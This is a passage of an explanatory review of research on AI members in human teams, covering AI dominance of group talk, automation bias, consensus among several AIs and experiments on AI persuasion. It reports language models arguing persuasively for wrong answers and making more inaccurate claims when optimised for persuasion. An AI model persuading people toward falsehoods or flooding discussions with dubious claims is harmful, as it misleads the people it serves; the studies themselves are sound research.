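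Whether 0.4 is too much depends on the AI's accuracy. The AI in the records meeting example had half the error variance of each colleague. In a team with two such colleagues, its warranted weight would be 0.5, so 0.4 would be slightly too low. If the AI were only as accurate as its teammates, its warranted weight would be a third. An AI can therefore write most of the words in a small team without having disproportionate influence.

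A second difficulty is that messages can be similar without agreeing. If a student objects that a compass is useless on the moon, the objection counts towards the AI's social impact because it responds to the AI's message about the compass. A student who accepts the AI's suggestion by typing "ok" adds little to that measure, because the reply has almost no content to compare with the AI's. Social impact can therefore be low in a team that defers to the AI on everything.

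Choi and colleagues saw signs of such deference when they read the chats. The AI proposed ways to sort the items, set priorities, and repeatedly asked its teammates to agree. In many teams, the students replied with short, often passive approval. They also asked the AI whether items were important. The AI's wording resembled a leader's. "We", "us" and "our" made up 5.2 percent of its words, compared with 2.3 percent of the students'. Choi and colleagues infer from examples that students reasoned less themselves and deferred more, but they do not count how often this happened.

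The experiment could not test for deference directly because it went straight from a survey about earlier experience to the discussion, without collecting initial rankings from the students and the AI. Nobody can therefore calculate how much the AI influenced a team, or whether that influence was excessive.

A later paper by Nixon and colleagues cites the research group's single-session work, which includes the rescue experiment, as evidence that an AI teammate can "change the moral decisions a group reaches". If so, the AI did influence the outcome, but there is no standard for how much influence an AI should have on a moral decision.

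The five-week classroom study offers some evidence that students do not simply agree with an AI. Their replies to it contained markedly fewer words of assent, such as "yes" and "okay", than their replies to each other, and were less sociable in tone. But this AI had an unusual role. In some teams it raised "what if" questions, which people have little reason to answer with "agreed". In others it encouraged quiet members. Its instructions also kept it from giving final answers.

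### What happened between the students

In the rescue experiment, the two students in each mixed team scored about a third lower than students in all-human teams on both responsivity and social impact. According to SmarterArticles, their responsivity averaged 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-human teams, and their social impact averaged 0.068, compared with 0.099. They took up each other's ideas less, although their messages were about as new and as dense as those of students in all-human teams.

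This could make decisions worse even if nobody defers to the AI, because two students who hardly respond to each other are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

The researchers point out a weakness in this comparison. Mixed teams had two students and all-human teams had three, so each student in a mixed team had only one other student to respond to. Some of the difference may come from having one fewer student rather than from the AI. Including teams of two students without an AI would have separated the two explanations.

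Three other findings are too ambiguous to settle the matter. SmarterArticles stresses that participation per student was lower in the mixed teams, although one might expect each of two students to talk more than each of three, to fill the gap. But participation is measured as a share of the messages, so if the AI sends more than an equal share, the students' average share must be less than equal, however much they write. The raw counts from the survival teams are more useful. Students who worked with an AI wrote about a fifth fewer messages than students who did not, but the difference may be due to chance.

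The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two kinds of team widened during the 18 minutes, and concluded that the negative social effect was immediate. But a difference in group size would produce the same pattern, because it is also present from the first message.

The survival experiment had the same imbalance of two students against three but found no such drop. Students with an AI scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on responsivity and social impact than students without one. This suggests that group size alone does not lower the scores, and that an AI member does not always lower them. The two experiments differed in task, model and instructions, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. People may need each other's reactions more when they discuss what rescuers owe a reckless climber than when they rank survival items such as matches and oxygen tanks.

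Students in the mixed rescue teams also reported less belonging (4.58 against 5.27) and a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice. The difference in belonging was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, while the difference in voice was clearly significant. Within the mixed teams, the larger the AI's share of the conversation, the less valued students felt (a correlation of −0.52). With only 16 teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. Graffius points out that the researchers did not vary the AI's share of the talk, so the correlation can't show that its talking made students feel less valued.

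### When people fall quiet

An AI's share of the talk also rises if its teammates say less, and a piloting experiment shows how this can happen. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. Each pilot controlled a different part of the movement and saw only part of the view. In 12 teams, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well. In the other 10 teams, the third pilot was a participant new to the task.

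The teams with Alice passed fewer rings at the harder levels, despite having an expert on board. Alice spoke more often and for longer than the two participants, but this doesn't show that Alice crowded them out, because the human pilots in Alice's seat in the other teams spoke significantly more often than Alice did. Everyone in Alice's teams tended to talk less, and Alice talked most mainly because the participants had become so quiet. The seat probably played a part too, since whoever held it also gave commands most often in the all-human teams.

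The study suggests that people may speak less when they believe a teammate is an AI. It isn't evidence of how language models talk, because a person was doing the talking. The researchers also ran the two kinds of team in separate phases with different participants, so other differences between the phases could have contributed to people speaking less. If the belief does have this effect, making a real AI member write less would only partly restore the balance.

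### Borrowed words

People can also be influenced by an AI without intending to be. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) tested this in the second of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*. Twenty teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle while a voice assistant interjected from a script, unable to respond to anything they said. The assistant had either a human-sounding or a robotic voice and was either helpful or unhelpful, with five teams for each combination. Participants generally did not trust it, and 77 percent disagreed that it belonged to the team.

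The researchers wanted to know whether teams adopted the assistant's names for things. People working on the same problem come to use the same words anyway, so the researchers looked for changes right after the assistant spoke. If a team had been talking about "diamonds" and switched to "gems" just after the assistant said "gems", while its words for other objects stayed the same, they attributed the switch to the assistant.

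Across all teams, the assistant's words for important objects spread slightly (a coefficient of 0.06). The effect was largest, at 0.15, when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. Riedl and colleagues report that teams with an unhelpful assistant resisted its words for core parts of the task but still picked up its words for peripheral ones. But the effect on core terms disappeared only when the unhelpful assistant sounded robotic. When it sounded human, the effect was about 0.11, which was not significantly lower than with a helpful human-sounding assistant. For peripheral terms, the reported 0.27 is the difference between unhelpful and helpful assistants. The effect in teams with an unhelpful assistant comes to about 0.11, because helpful assistants' peripheral words became rarer after they spoke.

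The assistant also changed what the teams talked about. They were much more likely to discuss an object if the assistant had just mentioned it. This may affect decisions more than whether a team says "gems" or "diamonds". In a hidden profile task, an AI member that keeps returning the discussion to what everyone already knows could do harm without persuading anyone. Riedl and colleagues did not test this. Teams could also discuss an object and still reject what the assistant said about it, and the assistant's title of "Puzzle Master" may have given it some authority.

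Their first experiment is relevant to an AI that advises one person in private. Participants answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had set to sound either empathic or formal. They then discussed the task face to face with another person, and their speech showed traces of the AI's language. Someone who consults an AI before a meeting may repeat its way of describing the problem as well as its answer.

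### Persuasive models in a game of suspicion

Groups do not always follow an assertive AI. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each language model a questionnaire to measure whether it leaned towards persuading others or accommodating them. They then had the models play an eight-player version of Werewolf, in which two players are secretly wolves and the other six try to identify them by discussion and voting before the wolves eliminate the group.

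When roles were assigned at random, the more persuasive models won between 40 and 51 percent of their games, and the more compliant ones won between 54 and 57 percent. Each model played 72 games, so the most successful persuasive model won only two fewer than the least successful compliant one (37 and 39). The pattern is suggestive, but it depends mainly on the persuasive models that won least often. The labels are also relative, since all the models scored between 86 and 95 on the questionnaire.

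He and colleagues suggest that persuasive players draw attention, which is dangerous when everybody is looking for a liar. The results with fixed roles fit this explanation. When persuasive models played the wolves, the wolves won 10 percent of the games in two line-ups. When compliant models played them, the wolves won 45 percent. However, different companies' models played the wolves in these line-ups, so some may simply have been better at the game.

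People took part in only 20 games, always as one person among seven models. The person's side won 7 of the 10 games in which the person opposed the wolves and 8 of the 10 in which the person was a wolf. The researchers consider this consistent with the games between models, but ten games of each kind are too few to tell. The results also record only which side won, not who changed whose vote. The results do show that the value of speaking up depends on the situation. People in an ordinary meeting seldom suspect that a colleague is secretly working against them, so an AI that argues forcefully there may meet much less resistance than it would in Werewolf.

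### Why language models write so much

One cause is the way companies train the models. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model until its answers get higher scores. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

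P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. People tend to favour longer answers, which look more thorough and are more likely to include what the reader wanted. Suppose they choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time. The reward model will then score the longer one about 0.4 higher. Making answers more accurate is hard, but making them longer is easy and raises the score on almost any question. Without a correction for length, training therefore tends to produce longer answers.

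In the five-week classroom study, teams similarly rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, and the students' earlier trust in AI did not predict their ratings. After the first session, the researchers loosened the AI's constraints because of feedback that it contributed little. Tuning an AI member by its teammates' ratings is likely to make it talk more. These ratings may also fail to reflect a drawback, since the students in the rescue experiment felt less valued where the AI took up more of the conversation.

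The training comparisons usually involve an answer to one person. A long answer takes that person longer to read, but it doesn't stop anyone else from speaking. In a group chat, a five-sentence reply to one member also pushes another member's question up the screen. An AI trained on one-to-one conversations has had little reason to account for this. Many chat systems also reply to every message they receive, which makes sense with one user but not in a group.

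Telling the model to be brief has a limited effect. Choi and colleagues note that GPT-4 did not consistently follow the instruction to write short, natural replies. The instruction was also vague. A 31-word reply, which is short for a chatbot, is long in a conversation where people write eight words at a time. The same instructions asked the AI to share insights, build on others' ideas and show empathy, all of which make replies longer. The system also gave the model a running summary of the earlier conversation, which may have led it to repeat what the team had already said.

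GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are old models, and a newer one may follow an instruction about length more reliably. The group experiments give little evidence either way. He and colleagues included more recent models but limited the length of all messages so that wordiness would not affect the results. How much a current model would write in a team without a length limit is still unknown.

Designers can control how often an AI member speaks without relying on the model's judgment. Yan and colleagues had each AI check the chat about every 25 seconds and gave it a 50 percent chance of writing something, which comes to roughly 12 messages in ten minutes. It could not write more than three messages in a row. They chose this schedule partly to prevent the AI from dominating. Supportive and contrarian AIs followed the same schedule, but supportive ones improved the discussion, while contrarian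 ones lowered its quality and made people feel less safe to speak up. The difference therefore probably came from what the AIs wrote and how they wrote it.

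## Do people in groups catch an AI's mistakes better than people alone?

When an AI member makes a mistake in a meeting, several people have the chance to notice it, but that helps only if somebody checks what the AI wrote. Psychologists studying aviation found decades ago that people who work with a reliable machine often stop checking it.

### Two kinds of error

By the 1990s, computers on board aircraft calculated routes, navigated and watched for faults. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, studied how this affected flight crews. They used the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for themselves. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two resulting errors. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong instruction without verifying it, or even though other instruments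 contradict it. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because the computer reports a fire. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a failing engine that set off no alarm. In a meeting, the equivalents would be accepting a figure that the AI made up and failing to notice that its summary leaves out an objection.

Skitka had 80 students fly a simulator, steering with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew the aid could be wrong and the map and gauges were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

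Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The published averages imply that they got about eleven more events right when the aid was right, and about six fewer when it was wrong or silent. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so the students could have done almost as well by obeying it every time. They also underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82 percent when the true figure was 94 percent.

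People might follow a computer's wrong instruction because they never check the other instruments, or because they check them and trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to turn off. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from not checking the other instruments. If so, a second person should help, since two people have twice the opportunity to check.

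### The second crew member

Skitka and colleagues tested this with 48 students who flew alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, and both students were responsible for watching the instruments. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

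*Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports that the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

The co-pilots may have helped a little, but much less than an independent second check would have. A student who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31 percent of them. If two such students watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, and the pair would miss about 0.6 events instead of 1.85. Given how much the crews varied, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have missed a reduction of half an event.

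The multiplication problems are one likely reason. Another is that people make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when detecting brief flashes on a screen. A modest amount of loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone checks half of the computer's instructions, and each member of a pair checks only 30 percent because the other is there, the pair together checks 51 percent.

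The two students also watched the same aid. Its announcements drew their attention to the same gauge, and when it was silent, neither had a particular reason to look. Similarly, colleagues who all read the same AI summary before a meeting are each likely to overlook whatever it leaves out.

The experiment also tested simple remedies. Telling students they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce their errors, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The explanation had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because a wrong instruction at least gives people something to check.

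A parallel NASA study with professional pilots found automation bias in two-person crews as well, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half got the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases.

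The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with the planted errors.

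The harm from a single piece of wrong advice must have been larger than these averages suggest. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the adjusted drop on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that around 70 percent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians probably never saw the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done with no advice. GPT-4o is an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

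Experience gives some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

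Knowing about AI may not help people notice when an AI is dominating their reasoning. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) mentions a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the US law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but worse at judging it.

### When several AIs agree

If people can't reliably catch an AI's mistakes, advice from other AIs might help. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three subjects: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They gave a first answer, read the AIs' predictions and reasons, then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple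 statistical models, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each model was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people's first answers.

People gave slightly more accurate final answers with advice from three AIs than with advice from one on two of the three subjects (73.7 versus 70.6 percent for income). Advice from five AIs did not improve accuracy further. Whether the AIs agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows what people in the three-AI groups did when their first answer differed from the majority's.

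| Subject | Kept a right answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer, one AI dissenting | Switched to the right answer, AIs unanimous | Switched to the right answer, one AI dissenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A single dissenting AI made people much more likely to keep a right answer when the majority was wrong, but also less likely to give up a wrong answer when the majority was right. Their final accuracy in these disputes was no better with a dissenter, and for income it was slightly worse.

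People had good reason to trust a unanimous panel more than a split one. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 93 percent of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70 percent of the time when they split two to one. Someone who understood this would defer less when one AI dissented, even if they felt no pressure to conform. But AIs seldom make independent errors. Tsuchiya and Baba's models learned from the same 500 cases, so their unanimous answers were probably right less than 93 percent of the time.

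Tsuchiya and Baba think that people were partly calculating and partly conforming. One participant described changing their mind on the principle of a majority vote, while another "felt I had to go along". In a second study, the researchers gave the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone, but this did not significantly change how much people relied on them.

The benefit of a dissenter is less certain in larger panels. With five AIs, one dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on reoffending and dating. But the dissenter did not significantly help people keep correct answers on any subject, and on reoffending their accuracy in disputes fell from 67 to 37 percent.

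In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) tracked how 127 people's opinions changed as they chatted with three GPT-4o agents. Participants reported their opinion and confidence after each of four rounds. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, two agents supported the participant and one disagreed. In the last, one agent opposed the participant at first, and then the two supporters changed sides one after the other.

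On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when only one did. Their confidence rose quickly when all three agents opposed them. When the agents changed their minds one by one, people's confidence rose later but stayed high, as if they took each change as new evidence. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

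Three opponents also produce more arguments than one, so agreement alone may not explain the difference. Lee and Lee measured whether people changed their opinions, but not whether they ended up right. Some participants were suspicious of the agents and dismissed the supportive ones as "yes-men", or took repetitive agreement as a sign of coordination and held on to their own view more firmly.

### A second opinion from a person

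A human colleague might be a better check than another AI, especially if the colleague hasn't seen the first AI's answer. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI that got 15 of them right. Most participants also saw a second opinion from someone who had read the reviews without the AI. The researchers chose peers who agreed with the AI about 77, 50 or 30 percent of the time.

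Second opinions from peers made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, and the effect was larger when the peers disagreed with the AI more often. But people also rejected more of its right answers, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so rejecting one more percentage point of its right answers cancelled out the benefit of avoiding three more points of its wrong ones.

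Some of these second opinions were also poor. The AI made only five mistakes in the 20 reviews, so a peer who agreed with it on just six could have been right about at most 11, counting all six agreements and the five mistakes. Most of that peer's objections were therefore wrong. An independent colleague helps when they disagree mainly where the AI is wrong, but indiscriminate disagreement just makes everyone trust the AI less.

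In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The effects were much the same, so people responded to the disagreement itself and not to whether it came from a human.

A third experiment, with 336 people, let some of them decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the peers giving second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. The researchers compared them with similar participants, though people who ask for second opinions may still differ from those who don't. Still, it makes sense that a second opinion is most useful when someone already has a doubt.

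### Groups that decide together

In each of these experiments, one person made the final decision. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared individuals with groups in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, where participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation.

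Voting alone can make groups rely on an AI more than individuals do, even without loafing or pressure to conform. If each of three people would accept a particular wrong answer 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of them will accept it 78 percent of the time. Discussion can reverse this in eureka problems, where one member who sees the mistake can convince the rest. The group then accepts the wrong answer only when all three miss the mistake, which happens 34 percent of the time. In this task, no member could prove to the others whether a defendant would reoffend, so the groups had little chance to benefit from their most alert member.

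Trivia questions are closer to eureka problems and give a group a much better chance of catching an AI's mistakes. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two tournaments in which 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, the human players first discussed the question and gave an answer. They then saw two AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and agreed on a final answer.

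The human players' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and an AI picked at random from the team's two was right 59.4 percent of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, compared with the 77.6 percent they would have reached by choosing the right AI whenever at least one was right. Teams over-relied on the AI, giving up a right answer for a wrong one, in only 1.7 percent of the cases in which they could have. They under-relied on it, keeping a wrong answer when an AI had the right one, in 3.9 percent.

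These figures are strong evidence against the idea that people in groups simply defer to an AI. They don't show that people generally trust AI too little, because both rates are low and come from few cases. The published accuracies suggest roughly twenty missed opportunities and ten abandoned right answers among 1,440 decisions.

The conditions were also favourable. The players were good at the task and had committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers. The question writers aimed for questions on which humans and AIs had different weaknesses. The AIs gave their answers only once, whereas an AI in a discussion can keep arguing. No one played alone with the AIs, so we can't tell from the tournament how much of the success came from being in a group.

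The AIs' explanations sometimes helped a team check an answer. In one case, one AI agreed with the players with 95 percent confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80 percent confidence. One player trusted the second AI's explanation more because it cited the text of the question, and the team switched to its answer, which was correct. When teams chose between conflicting answers by confidence, they were right only about half of the time.

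Agreement also misled these teams. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10 percent. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept its wrong answer 64.5 percent of the time. Such cases can have made up at most about 6 percent of the opportunities for under-reliance, because the overall under-reliance rate was only 3.9 percent. They would be more common in a team whose AI tends to make the same mistakes as its members.

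The teams also had to decide whether to let an AI answer without consulting them. On the other type of question, any player could interrupt with an answer, and a wrong answer shut the whole team out of that question. When they interrupted, the AIs were wrong 29 percent of the time and the humans 20 percent. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90 percent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI for the rest of the game.

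Muting an AI teammate helped eight of the nine teams, but 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best in hindsight. Players who rarely accepted a wrong answer when they could discuss it first were slow to stop an AI that answered on its own. On these questions they saw its mistakes only after it had answered, and they needed to see several before they could tell whether the AI was bad at the game or just unlucky.

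## Are AI arguments persuasive because they are right, or because there are more of them?

A trivia player who knows some history can often tell a good explanation from a bad one. On many questions nobody in the group knows enough to do this, and an AI may then win people over simply because it says so much. Researchers can test how much being right matters by telling an AI to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. If being right makes the AI persuasive, people should follow it far more often when it argues for the right answer.

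### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Of these, 888 each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and the other 354 tried to persuade some of them. Some quiz takers worked alone, some chatted with a human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

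For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, so Claude did not choose its side. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

| Quiz takers' partner | Chose the answer the partner argued for | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.2% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% |
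| Person, arguing for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| Person, arguing for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% |

(Choosing the answer that an honest partner argues for should amount to answering correctly, yet the published figures for Claude differ by six points. It is safer to compare figures within a column than across the two.)

Claude persuaded people more than the paid humans did, both when it argued for right answers and when it argued for wrong ones. On balance, it corrected about 41 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22 percent of those that would have been right. By this measure, its arguments were almost twice as likely to change an answer when they were true. Arguing for wrong answers still changed accuracy more (a 15-point drop) than arguing for right ones (a 12-point gain), because people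 working alone were already right 70 percent of the time, which left far more right answers to spoil. Part of the advantage of true arguments may come from guessing, because people who had the wrong answer may not have held it very firmly.

We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how accurate such an AI must be to help its partner. If its arguments were as effective as Claude's, it would help if it was right on more than about 55 percent of questions. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time would raise the partner's accuracy from 70 to about 77 percent. These estimates assume that the AI argues equally hard whether it is right or wrong, and that its mistakes don't cluster on the questions that people also find difficult.

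Claude became less persuasive during the quiz. It started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, mostly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, they followed Claude 61 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People therefore follow an AI less after it argues for a wrong answer, if they know the right answer themselves.

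People seem to learn much less when they don't know the answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used counterintuitive questions on science, logic and probability. Students in a pre-test got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Participants answered 30 of these questions and then discussed five of them with an AI, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could still persuade people in the fifth.

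When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the rates were 38 and 48 percent respectively, not a significant difference. Arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

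The results of the two experiments are consistent if a true argument persuades better only when listeners know enough to check it, as Liu's quiz takers usually did and Jones's students did not. A team that is hiring someone or setting a budget is more like the students without feedback.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower AI

If truth isn't the main reason AI persuades people, the amount it writes might be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed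 to persuade by providing information.

The AIs moved people about 13 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. By the same measure, ordinary online workers moved people by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and spending about eight paid hours on research. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AIs'.

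In the fourth experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, so the AI's advantage extended beyond survey answers to actual donations.

In the second of the four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and restricting the AI. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them how much they had persuaded the other person in each earlier conversation and what the AI would have written in their place. The restricted AI had to write messages as short as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

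| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Coaching improved the debaters' results by one point, which could be due to chance. When the AI was restricted so that it lost its speed and long messages, it had no detectable advantage over the coached debaters, the best human persuaders in the study. The difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

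This result is only partly encouraging for groups. The restriction cut the AI's messages to less than a fifth of their length but removed only about 30 percent of their effect. The remaining effect was about twice that of an ordinary online worker. Few teams include a champion debater with hours of coaching, so an AI could still out-argue most of its colleagues even if it wrote no more than they did.

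The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't fully separate their effects. Length seems the more likely cause. The slower AI's conversations had about as many turns as the fast one's (6.4 and 6.5), so the delay did not make people give up sooner. But a pause gives people time to think of objections, which could have mattered too.

Even in this experiment, telling the models to be brief did not reliably work. Some kept overshooting the length they were told to aim for and others undershot it. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

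ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of the conversations already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through the conversations, its new target is (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words. This brings the model's overall average close to the debaters' average, but individual messages can still be much too long.

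### Claims, words and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. They had found signs of this in an earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

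Automated fact-checking, which the researchers compared with the work of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as the models made more claims. When instructed to provide information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. Otherwise it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. At those rates, a conversation with 25 claims would contain about 16 true and 9 false ones, compared with 8 true and 2 false in a conversation with 10.

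The researchers saw a similar trade-off when they selected for persuasion directly. They trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, then sent the person that reply. For the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The false claims don't seem to have made the arguments more persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing, and conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The first test is weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the errors are most likely a by-product of pushing a model to keep producing facts, which leads it to use more dubious ones.

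In the later study with the debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. Participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

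However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters picked their points better or responded more closely to what the other person had said. The researchers also never varied the number of claims by itself, so an AI that makes many claims may be persuasive partly for other reasons.

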